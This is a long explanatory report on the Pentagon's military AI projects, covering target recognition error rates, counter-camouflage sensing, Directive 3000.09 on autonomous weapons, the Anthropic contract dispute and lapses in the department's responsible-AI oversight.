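False alarms are easier to count. If software wrongly flags 1 percent of 30,000 pieces of debris, it produces 300 false alarms. One telescope, spending ten minutes on each, would need 50 hours of clear, dark sky to check them. The Space Force can buy some of the extra observations. GAO reported that its Joint Commercial Operations Cell spent $76.8 million on commercial data and services from January 2023 through September 2025, partly for tracking objects in space. Some Space Force officials complained to the auditors about licensing costs.

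Satellites can get a closer look at spacecraft than telescopes on the ground can. In September 2026 the Pentagon awarded Northrop Grumman and True Anomaly contracts for reconnaissance satellites that can monitor other spacecraft (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon taps Northrop Grumman, True Anomaly for recon satellites*). The program, GHOST-R, is for geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where many communications and early-warning satellites operate. A clear picture of a spacecraft's engine or docking arm would be better evidence than any pattern in the brightness of a dot seen from the ground.

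A weapon that stays switched off is the hardest to find, because it drifts and tumbles like real debris until someone activates it. By the same formula, an object that changes its speed by 10 meters a second can close a gap of 1,000 kilometers along its orbit in about nine hours. If radars measured its position only every 12 hours, it could arrive before the software received new data.

### How several sensors can defeat camouflage

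Stein and colleagues showed how badly camouflage can confuse a detector that uses only photographs. A counter-camouflage system would probably add other sensors, because a material that hides a vehicle from one sensor often fails against another. Green paint may match leaves in an ordinary photograph, but living plants reflect much more near-infrared light than most paints do. Cut branches stop matching living plants as they wilt. An engine can warm the netting above it, and some radar wavelengths pass through leaves and reflect off the metal underneath.

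In the table, a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar search for vehicles hidden under netting. The single-sensor figures are assumptions, and the combined figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent.

| What triggers a report | Hidden vehicles found | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30% | 1% |
| Infrared alone | 50% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 60% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 86% | 3% |
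| At least two of the three | 45% | 0.03% |

The system finds the most vehicles when it accepts a report from any sensor, but this triples the false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the vehicles. Good software instead weighs how strong each signal is. It can also treat a contradiction between sensors as a clue. For example, a strong metallic echo from a spot where the camera shows only a hedge deserves attention, even though a simple vote would count the camera image as evidence against a vehicle.

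This works only if the images line up in both place and time. If the infrared image is 10 meters out of place, the warm spot appears on a tree beside the vehicle. If the radar image is an hour older than the photograph, the vehicle may have moved.

The U.S. Air Force has looked for companies that could supply camouflage against visual, thermal and radar sensors for its recovery teams, which work near or behind enemy lines. A single cover of this kind can hide a target from all three sensors at once, which undermines the table's assumption that their errors are independent. Developers therefore need to test against such material, because a test with ordinary netting would overstate their system's performance.

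The Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on seeing through camouflage. According to Inside Defense, Morgan Bishop, a program manager there, described a project that uses machine learning to combine data from several sensors. It was meant to counter camouflage and speed up intelligence analysis. Another project, CATCH, involves the company Matrix Research and is supposed to tell friendly, enemy and civilian objects apart despite camouflage, decoys and false signals, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Matrix Research to use artificial intelligence (AI) for combat identification*. Neither article mentions GAO's list, so we can't tell from them who owns the project in the caption.

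### The projects nobody has described

Press accounts don't attribute any of the work they describe to the DTRA. The DIA may share in the image search, but it also has other AI work, including MARS, a database of foreign military forces, so its project may not involve images.

The range of possibilities is even wider for the Air Force. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) describes uses that include battle management, cyber defense and predictive maintenance. The counter-camouflage project would fit the service's research, but so would many others, so the fit isn't evidence that the project belongs to the Air Force.

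### What happens when the software is wrong

The same mistake can be trivial or deadly, depending on what people do with the output.

| Use | Effect of a false report | Effect of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image search for an analyst's report | A wasted look, if the analyst notices | An incomplete report that appears complete |
| Image search for choosing targets | Possibly an attack on the wrong place | An enemy weapon survives |
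| Threats in orbit | Wasted telescope time, or an unfounded accusation | Little or no warning of an attack on a satellite |
| Counter-camouflage | A covered civilian object looks like a hidden weapon | Troops may walk into an ambush |

Maven has supported both intelligence reporting and target selection, so readers can tell little about the risk of a particular use from the name alone. Someone choosing a target may have only minutes to decide and can't undo a strike, whereas an analyst writing a report on a foreign army can wait for the next satellite image.

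Errors about objects in orbit would usually leave more time for checking, since most suspicious objects drift for months without threatening anything. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when a government that already expects an attack could take a false report that debris has started moving toward an early-warning satellite as a sign that the attack has begun. Confirmation from a second radar would then be worth waiting for, even if the delay carried serious risks.

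Counter-camouflage treats hiding as a sign of military use, but farmers also put tarpaulins over machinery, and families in a war zone may hide a car from both sides. A sensor can detect metal and heat under a cover, but not whose vehicle it is or what it is for. CATCH's developers want operators to trust the system without relying on it for life-critical decisions. That limit is sensible but would be hard to keep in combat, where telling friends and civilians from enemies is itself a life-critical decision.

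No such comparison is possible for the undescribed projects. A maintenance program that misclassifies a worn part and a battle-management program that misclassifies an aircraft would both count as Air Force AI.

A report can also become more dangerous after an analyst has approved it. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and that the databases they used to check targets still listed the embassy at its old address. China rejected this explanation. No AI was involved, but an AI image search could fill such databases much faster, and the entries would be harmless until someone used them to plan a strike. Planners would be less likely to hit the wrong building if each entry showed the date of its image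 and whether a person had checked it, and if they looked at a new image before every attack.

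## Which rules apply to military AI and to weapons that select targets?

Some of the rules for the ten projects are more binding than others. The law of armed conflict binds the whole US military, and a serious breach can be a war crime. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an internal order that the department can rewrite, and most of the projects may fall outside it. The department's principles for responsible AI cover all ten projects, but they are far less detailed than the directive. They set broad goals and leave a lot to the people applying them.

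### The law of armed conflict

The main written source for the rules on attacks is a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the core rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. These rules govern the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and an unreliable recognition system can make it harder for them to comply.

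Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. In the farmland example, about five out of six reports were wrong, so a unit that fired at every report would mostly hit tractors, sheds and rocks. The law sets no minimum percentage of correct reports. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. A report from that software alone would be poor grounds for dropping the presumption, and heat from an engine or a clear picture would be better.

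An honest mistake does not by itself violate the rule, because the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. The error rate therefore matters, because a commander who knows that most reports are false can hardly call acting on a false one an honest mistake. If nobody had tested the software in snow, a commander who used it in snow might have an excuse, and the officials who put it into service could be at fault.

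Distinction can also depend on facts that the software does not check. For example, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering, but their tank looks the same as it did before they began to surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose software reports a rocket launcher beside a house where four people live. If only half of such reports are right, the expected advantage is about half of what it would be for a confirmed launcher. The danger to the four people is the same, and the supposed launcher may be a truck with a civilian driver. The law gives no formula for comparing lives with military advantage, but a commander who treats a doubtful report as certain will overestimate the advantage.

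The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Checking again with a different sensor is often feasible, though less so when a missile is seconds away. Cancelling an attack requires a way to stop the weapon. If a drone flies for ten minutes without a radio link, operators can't call it back during that time, even if a school bus stops beside the target.

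### A directive for weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets first.

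An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as every T-72, is too broad to qualify. A drone sent to attack one tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a district for any T-72 is autonomous, even if both run the same recognition software.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in the online law journal Just Security, describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered for cover. The directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones did so unlawfully. Better target recognition would not settle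 this, because a tank's appearance rarely reveals which formation it came from.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how a military uses it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. A change in the drones' software settings or their operators' instructions could make them autonomous weapons.

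### What "appropriate" human judgment means

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. For example, a person may need to examine each target in a crowded town, but could reasonably let a ship's defenses fire at every incoming missile in an empty sea.

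The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, although many people take the phrase to mean that. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version didn't change this. When it came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

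The directive is more specific about design and testing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt its operator for new instructions. Its controls must be clear to trained operators and show them how to switch functions on and off. Tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt, which should mean using decoys and camouflage as well as clear images of tanks. These requirements address many of the failures that Shaya and others measured in recognition software. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and it defines success as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

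### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review. The rule covers prototypes once troops use them in operations, so a service can't avoid it by taking a fast-track route like the one the Army has used for the XM30.

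An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. This rule could matter a great deal for neural networks, which developers retrain often. Someone has to judge whether a retrained network differs "substantially", because the directive gives no numerical test.

Several types of weapon do not need the senior review:

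- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The rest of the directive, including its testing requirements, still applies to these weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for other autonomous weapons if there is an urgent military need.

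Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no known direct denial from the Pentagon. Because the reviews are secret, the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no such weapon is in use.

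### A revision with a missed deadline

The directive's last publicly known revision was in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, requires an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

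The president's order calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but it does not specify how the rules on autonomous weapons should change. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid rewrite of those rules. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the letter focused on possible harm to American troops and allies. This concern is sensible because recognition software that mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one endangers soldiers as well as civilians.

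Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill on June 10. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. To meet the human-judgment requirement, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also require the military to collect reports of failures and near misses, and it would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

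These rules are more concrete than the directive, but the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of such technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check the weapons. The committee draft has no legal force until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

The directive's detailed requirements cover only weapons. For AI in general, the department adopted five ethical principles in February 2020:

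| Principle | What it requires | Application to target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and remain responsible for AI | An officer answers for a strike based on a false report |
| Equitable | The department takes steps to reduce unintended bias | Developers check whether the software mistakes some groups' vehicles for targets more often |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit it | Analysts can find out which images trained the network |
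| Reliable | AI has well-defined uses and is safe and effective in them | A network tested in deserts needs new tests before use in a city |
| Governable | People can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | An operator can stop the software when false alarms surge |

The six tenets of May 2021 describe how the department should put the principles into practice, covering governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, development and purchasing, how requirements are set, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. The department's 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided this work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to particular offices. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort the department completed called for components to name or hire someone to lead their work on responsible AI. One purpose of GAO's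 audit was to find out how far the department had carried out the rest.

These principles are so broad that few actions would clearly violate them. For example, a program manager can call a system "reliable" after one test on familiar terrain, because the principle does not specify how many other kinds of terrain to try. The principles constrain weapons more, because the senior officials who review an autonomous weapon must check that its use of AI is consistent with both the principles and the 2022 plan. A program that searches satellite images does not have to pass that review.

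### What the January 2026 strategy changed

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 put speed first. It called for an "AI first" force, set new timelines for AI development, and directed the department to measure how new AI affects military missions. The duty to test still applies, but program managers with deadlines have less time for it. If the department counts completed missions but not false alarms, a fast, unreliable system will look better than it is.

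The strategy changed the meaning of "responsible AI," which, according to GAO, now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy lists the purposes for which a company bars customers from using its model. The strategy also made a model's objectivity a main criterion for purchases. The older guidance was mostly about what the department should do to make AI trustworthy, but now the department also has to avoid suppliers that restrict how it may use AI.

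A company's restrictions on its AI model can be stricter than the law. The law of armed conflict does not ban autonomous weapons as a class, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. A company that refuses to let its model control one is therefore forbidding a use that the Pentagon may consider lawful.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

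On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department had used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

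After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the court delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court decided whether the government could exclude the company under that law, not whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude would be reliable enough to control one.

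The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to a supplier's veto. Its commanders answer to an elected government, and a company that could switch off a system in wartime would have great power without that accountability. But Anthropic could have a reason to refuse even a lawful use, because an unreliable model can kill the wrong people. If companies can't set limits in their contracts, the remaining safeguards are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, and the department is rewriting the most detailed of those rules.

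Trump's June order extended the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. They must ensure, through contracts or other measures, that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Of the ten projects, the Marine Corps and Cyber Command agents are the most likely to run into this issue because they need large language models, which companies usually sell with usage policies. The department or a contractor can more easily train its own network, and set the terms for its use, if the network only recognizes vehicles.

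### Which rules reach the ten projects

The five principles apply to all ten projects. The law of armed conflict becomes relevant whenever someone uses a project's output to plan or carry out an attack, even if the project contains no weapon. For example, an analyst who passes on an unchecked image label may contribute to an unlawful strike weeks later.

Directive 3000.09 covers fewer projects because it applies only to weapon systems. It expressly excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles and vessels. The table shows where each project probably belongs, based on short press descriptions.

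| Project | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
|---|---|
| Army: drone-spotting sensors | Depends on whether the Army treats the sensors as part of the XM30's weapons |
| Navy: target recognition from uncrewed craft | Not on an unarmed craft; yes if the software helps an armed one attack |
| SOCOM: CHAOS | Not for unarmed drones; yes if it coordinates attacks by armed ones |
| Cyber Command: agents for cyber operations | No, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities |
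| Marine Corps: agents for decisions | Probably not, if they only give advice |
| Space Force: threats in orbit | Probably not, if the software only sends warnings |
| Image search and counter-camouflage | Probably not, if the results go to analysts; yes as part of a weapon |
| Projects that press accounts don't describe | Unknown |

Small changes could move the Army's sensors from one category to another. If the software only shows the crew where a drone is, the Army can argue that it is a warning device, not a weapon system. But the sensors sit on an armed vehicle, and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems with software that tracks possible targets and points them out to operators. An Army lawyer who regarded the sensors and the gun as one system could therefore conclude that the directive already applies.

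| What the XM30's software does | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the crew a drone's position, with no link to a gun | Not a weapon system | No |
| Aims the gun at a drone that a soldier has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Selects and shoots drones attacking the vehicle, while the crew can stop it | Supervised autonomous weapon for defense | No |
| Selects and shoots enemy soldiers | Autonomous weapon | Yes |

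The Army could thus go from showing an alert on a screen to firing automatically at attacking drones without a senior review. Testing and legal requirements would still apply once the software was part of a weapon. The exception makes sense for objects about to hit a crewed vehicle, but it means senior officials don't have to check how well the software distinguishes enemy drones from friendly ones.

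Software that advises on attacks is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but if agents find a target, rank it, choose the weapon and draft the order, an officer may have little left to decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, argues that the Pentagon should treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system. That would close an obvious gap in the rules, though the department would have to decide where the chain begins, since almost any map or intelligence database can contribute to a strike.

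### The case for binding limits

Critics of the current rules want limits that a government can't waive or rewrite on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organization that promotes the Geneva Conventions, recommended a new treaty in 2021 that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal only with human supervision and limits on their targets, area and time of operation. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic also want a treaty, along with national laws and more open reviews under the directive. They point out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

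Their best argument is that a person switching on an autonomous weapon doesn't know the facts needed to judge proportionality. For example, an officer who launches a drone to search 50 square kilometers for armored vehicles over two hours doesn't know which vehicle the drone will attack or who will be standing beside that vehicle. The officer can make an estimate for the whole area beforehand, but it won't account for a family that arrives an hour later.

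Defenders of the present rules reply that the law already covers this case. Launching the drone is unlawful if the officer can't predict the danger to civilians well enough, but the same launch may be lawful in an empty desert. They argue that a new ban would only add a prohibition on launches that are now lawful. Artillery crews also fire at places they cannot see, and the law restricts when and where they may do so.

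That is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law, but a less convincing argument against more specific rules. Artillery hits roughly where the crew aims it, whereas a recognition network may fail in ways its operators have never seen, as Shaya's did on new ground. Limits on area and time would reduce the number of unexpected situations and would be easier to check afterwards than the word "appropriate".

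The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Trump's memorandum assigns responsibility the same way, and Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it relies on the military chain of command for accountability instead of outside regulators. But prosecutors usually need to prove that a person intended a crime or knowingly took a grave risk. If the operator, the commander and the developer each behaved reasonably, there might be nobody to convict for a wrongful attack. Requiring a named officer to approve each autonomous mission would help, provided that officer had received the system's error rates for similar conditions.

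### The case for speed

The Pentagon mainly argues that slow weapons lose to fast ones. If 20 drones attack an armored vehicle within 30 seconds and a soldier needs five seconds to approve each shot, the soldier can approve only six. Jamming also prevents approval by cutting the link between a drone and its operator. Supporters also argue that an enemy is less likely to attack a force that can respond quickly and in large numbers.

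The department is organizing itself around this idea. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the military's scattered work on drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders wanted the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with a mission that includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that cheap drones should destroy more expensive weapons. Humans find it harder to approve every target as the number of drones grows, although these plans don't require drones to select their own targets.

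The argument from speed is strongest for defense against drones and missiles. The two sides are also closest there, because the directive exempts such defenses from the senior review and the Red Cross proposal would allow many of them under supervision. The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts for vehicles for two hours, because it can often wait for a human's answer. If jamming blocks the answer, the drone can abandon its attack, but an enemy could then protect its tanks with a jammer.

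Whether faster weapons deter attacks is harder to establish. They may persuade an opponent that an attack would fail. But in a crisis, two sides with weapons that fire automatically could start exchanging fire after a false alarm, before either government understood what had happened. Supporters can fairly answer that American restraint would not slow the other side's weapons. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find and attack targets without an operator. A treaty could address that problem only if Russia joined and complied.

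Checking compliance with a treaty would be difficult because a drone whose strikes a person must approve and an autonomous one may look identical and differ by a few lines of code. This is a serious objection to a treaty, but not a decisive one. Countries agreed in 1995, without setting up inspections, to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban gave governments a clear rule that they could hold one another to. But armies had much less to lose by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up a weapon that keeps working when signals are jammed.

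### Where the UN talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the laser ban, is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its members have discussed them for more than a decade, and a group of government experts was still working on a draft text in 2025, including the definition of an autonomous weapon. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

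The UN's 2023 New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that countries had made modest progress but not met the main goals, partly because they disagreed on definitions. The expert group was due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November.

Whatever that conference decided, no new treaty limits American autonomous weapons in December 2026. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it and binds only the countries that accept it.

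## Did the ten projects follow the Pentagon's own rules?

According to the officials building them, the ten projects only partly followed the department's guidance on responsible AI. Four of the officials told GAO that no requirements for their project matched the six tenets of 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These gaps did not break a binding rule, because the tenets come from a memo. Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the memo was "not a department instruction", although the department had signaled that its components should carry it out.

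The reported survey results cover the tenets, not the law of armed conflict or Directive 3000.09. A project could therefore do badly and still be lawful, and a good result would not show that a weapon had passed the directive's senior review.

### What the officials answered

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 officials said their project had none |
| Risks in operational use | 6 officials said their offices had identified some, 4 said they had not |
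| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 officials expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 components had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 components had taken steps toward them |

EconoTimes reports all of these figures. Eisner gives the same figures for missing requirements, identified risks and uncertain monitoring, and Bot Mutiny gives the same figures for oversight.

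In military purchasing, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. Contractors build to it and testers check against it. The tenets call for responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements", according to the text published by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. For the Navy's recognition software, such a requirement could set a maximum false-alarm rate in rough seas. Without one, a contractor could fulfill its contract with software that misidentifies whitecaps as boats.

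The four officials who reported no matching requirements are fairly credible, since they had little reason to make their own projects look worse. But their answers don't prove that the projects are unsafe. A team may have strict limits on errors that its official did not connect with the tenets, and an early prototype may have no formal requirements at all. The other six projects did not necessarily have matching requirements, since some of their officials may have answered that they didn't know.

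The four teams that had identified no risks are a greater concern than the six that had, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have considered operational use. Any software that recognizes targets has some risks, and a careful team should look for them. A team could answer yes after finding a single minor risk, and the totals don't show whether any team fixed what it found.

AI systems need monitoring after testing because conditions change. Suppose analysts normally reject 20 percent of the reports from an image search, but reject 60 percent in the first week of snow. A team that tracks the rejections can warn users within days, though it would still need spot checks to find tanks the search missed. The Marine Corps agents have to work without a link to headquarters, so the unit's computer would have to store a record for someone to review later.

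Seven officials expected monitoring, but the totals don't show who would do it or what data they would use. The three who didn't know whether it would happen may have been working on prototypes, but adding monitoring costs less at the start, when developers decide what the software records, than after they have installed the software in a vehicle.

The results on oversight are the most favorable. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its project. However, "in guidance" means that a document provides for an oversight body or activity, which is weaker evidence of oversight than meeting minutes or a decision to delay a project. The figures also imply that at least two of the nine components with an oversight body, or the beginnings of one, had taken no steps in guidance toward oversight activities.

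The totals don't show how the gaps overlap. Three officials were unsure about monitoring and four were without matching requirements, so between four and seven projects had at least one of these problems. Including the four projects with no identified risks widens the range to between four and all ten. Press accounts also don't link the answers to particular projects, which matters because an unmonitored system could be one that recognizes targets or one that schedules repairs.

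### Classified networks and closed models

Two officials described obstacles that even a team willing to follow the rules can't easily remove. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. One such tool is the DOD's Responsible AI Toolkit, which the department described in a 2024 statement as a centralized process for tracking and improving AI projects.

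The military keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, so someone has to approve, install and update each tool on them. In the meantime, a team with a secret project can't use the ordinary version, because entering the project's details would be a security breach. The team could answer the same questions in its own document, but other teams would then find it harder to learn from the answers.

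This obstacle probably affects some of the riskiest work most. Projects that find targets or enter foreign networks need careful checks, and they are also more likely to be secret than a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes. GAO found in an earlier review that the department's first AI inventory left out classified activities, so the central office would have had trouble then counting the projects that lacked the tools.

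The Air Force respondent reported that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This makes the department's "traceable" principle hard to follow.

The Air Force can still test such a model by giving it new images and counting the errors. But testers who don't know what the training data contained have to guess where the model is weak. They may spend a month testing it on desert scenes like those it was trained on and never try snow. They may also unknowingly test it on pictures from its training set, which makes it seem more accurate than it is.

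A buyer has the most power to demand this information before signing a contract. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to look for models free from usage restrictions, but a company can permit every lawful use of a model without revealing how it trained the model.

Officials also told GAO that they could apply the guidance better if they had more access to expertise or to staff who knew the guidance. The CDAO is largely responsible for providing this help, but it had too few meetings and too few staff.

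### The council that stopped meeting

Since May 2021, the Responsible AI Working Council has been the permanent group for coordinating responsible AI work across the department, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Oliverio, CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division had not organized meetings because it had other priorities. The division was developing guidance for generative AI and contributing to government-wide resources on managing AI risks.

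The explanation is plausible. The DOD wrote in its 2024 statement that it was co-chairing a White House working group adapting the department's toolkit for other federal agencies. While the Pentagon's own components waited for a meeting, the division was doing useful work on responsible AI for at least part of this period, though some of it was for other agencies.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and found it hard to get other components' practices, which could have saved it some work if those components had already solved the same problems.

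It was also sometimes unclear who should help. The DOD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported in November 2024 that delays in issuing key documents had left the CDAO's roles poorly defined for the rest of the department. In May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, raised a related concern about accountability at a hearing on the Pentagon's AI.

GAO surveyed the officials in the summer of 2025, and most of them probably answered while the council was inactive, so their answers may describe a low point. The council has met again since, which could have helped some of the projects, but GAO has not published a second survey.

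The council still has no charter setting out its roles, its responsibilities and how often it must meet. GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again". If a charter required a meeting every three months, members could point to a missed one. But officials blamed the gap on competing work, and even with a charter the council could easily lapse again if the division has too few people to prepare the meetings.

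### Three people in ten posts

A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist and roles in areas such as systems engineering and program management. By February 2026 the office had filled three. GAO did not say which seven were vacant, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

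CDAO officials said the office was unlikely to fill the posts or increase staffing during the restructuring that followed its move to a lower level of the department in August 2025. The restructuring doesn't explain the whole shortage, because the department had authorized the positions in 2023, about two years before the move, though it might be a sensible reason to avoid hiring for posts that could soon disappear.

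If three people split the department's 378 known use cases, each would have 126 and could spend less than two working days a year on each one. Ten people could spend about six days on each. The division doesn't have to review every project, because the components are responsible for putting the guidance into practice, but three people can still answer only a small share of the questions that hundreds of teams might have. GAO found that the staff shortage had hindered the CDAO in taking further steps on responsible AI.

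Other parts of the CDAO share the work. Its Policy Branch uses what officials call policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. Officials told GAO that the Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. If it does, that could meet some of the Air Force's need for information about other components' practices.

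### A plan behind its own schedule

CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 tasks, or lines of effort, as incomplete. The other 35, about 55 percent, were finished. Bureaucracy Times compared that completion rate with the targets in one of the department's management plans. The table's last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Deadline (end of fiscal year) | Target | Finished tasks needed |
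|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 56% | 36 |
| September 2025 | 76% | 49 |
| September 2026 | 84% | 54 |

In April 2026 the department was still one task short of its target for September 2024. It had taken nearly four years to finish 35 tasks, and to meet the 2026 target it would have had to finish 19 more in about five months, roughly five times its average pace.

The count is a limited measure of progress. A nearly finished task counts the same as one nobody has started, and naming an official to lead the work counts as much as building a way to test AI systems. An office that wants a good score has a reason to do the easy tasks first, so the finished tasks may have been easier on average than the 29 that remained.

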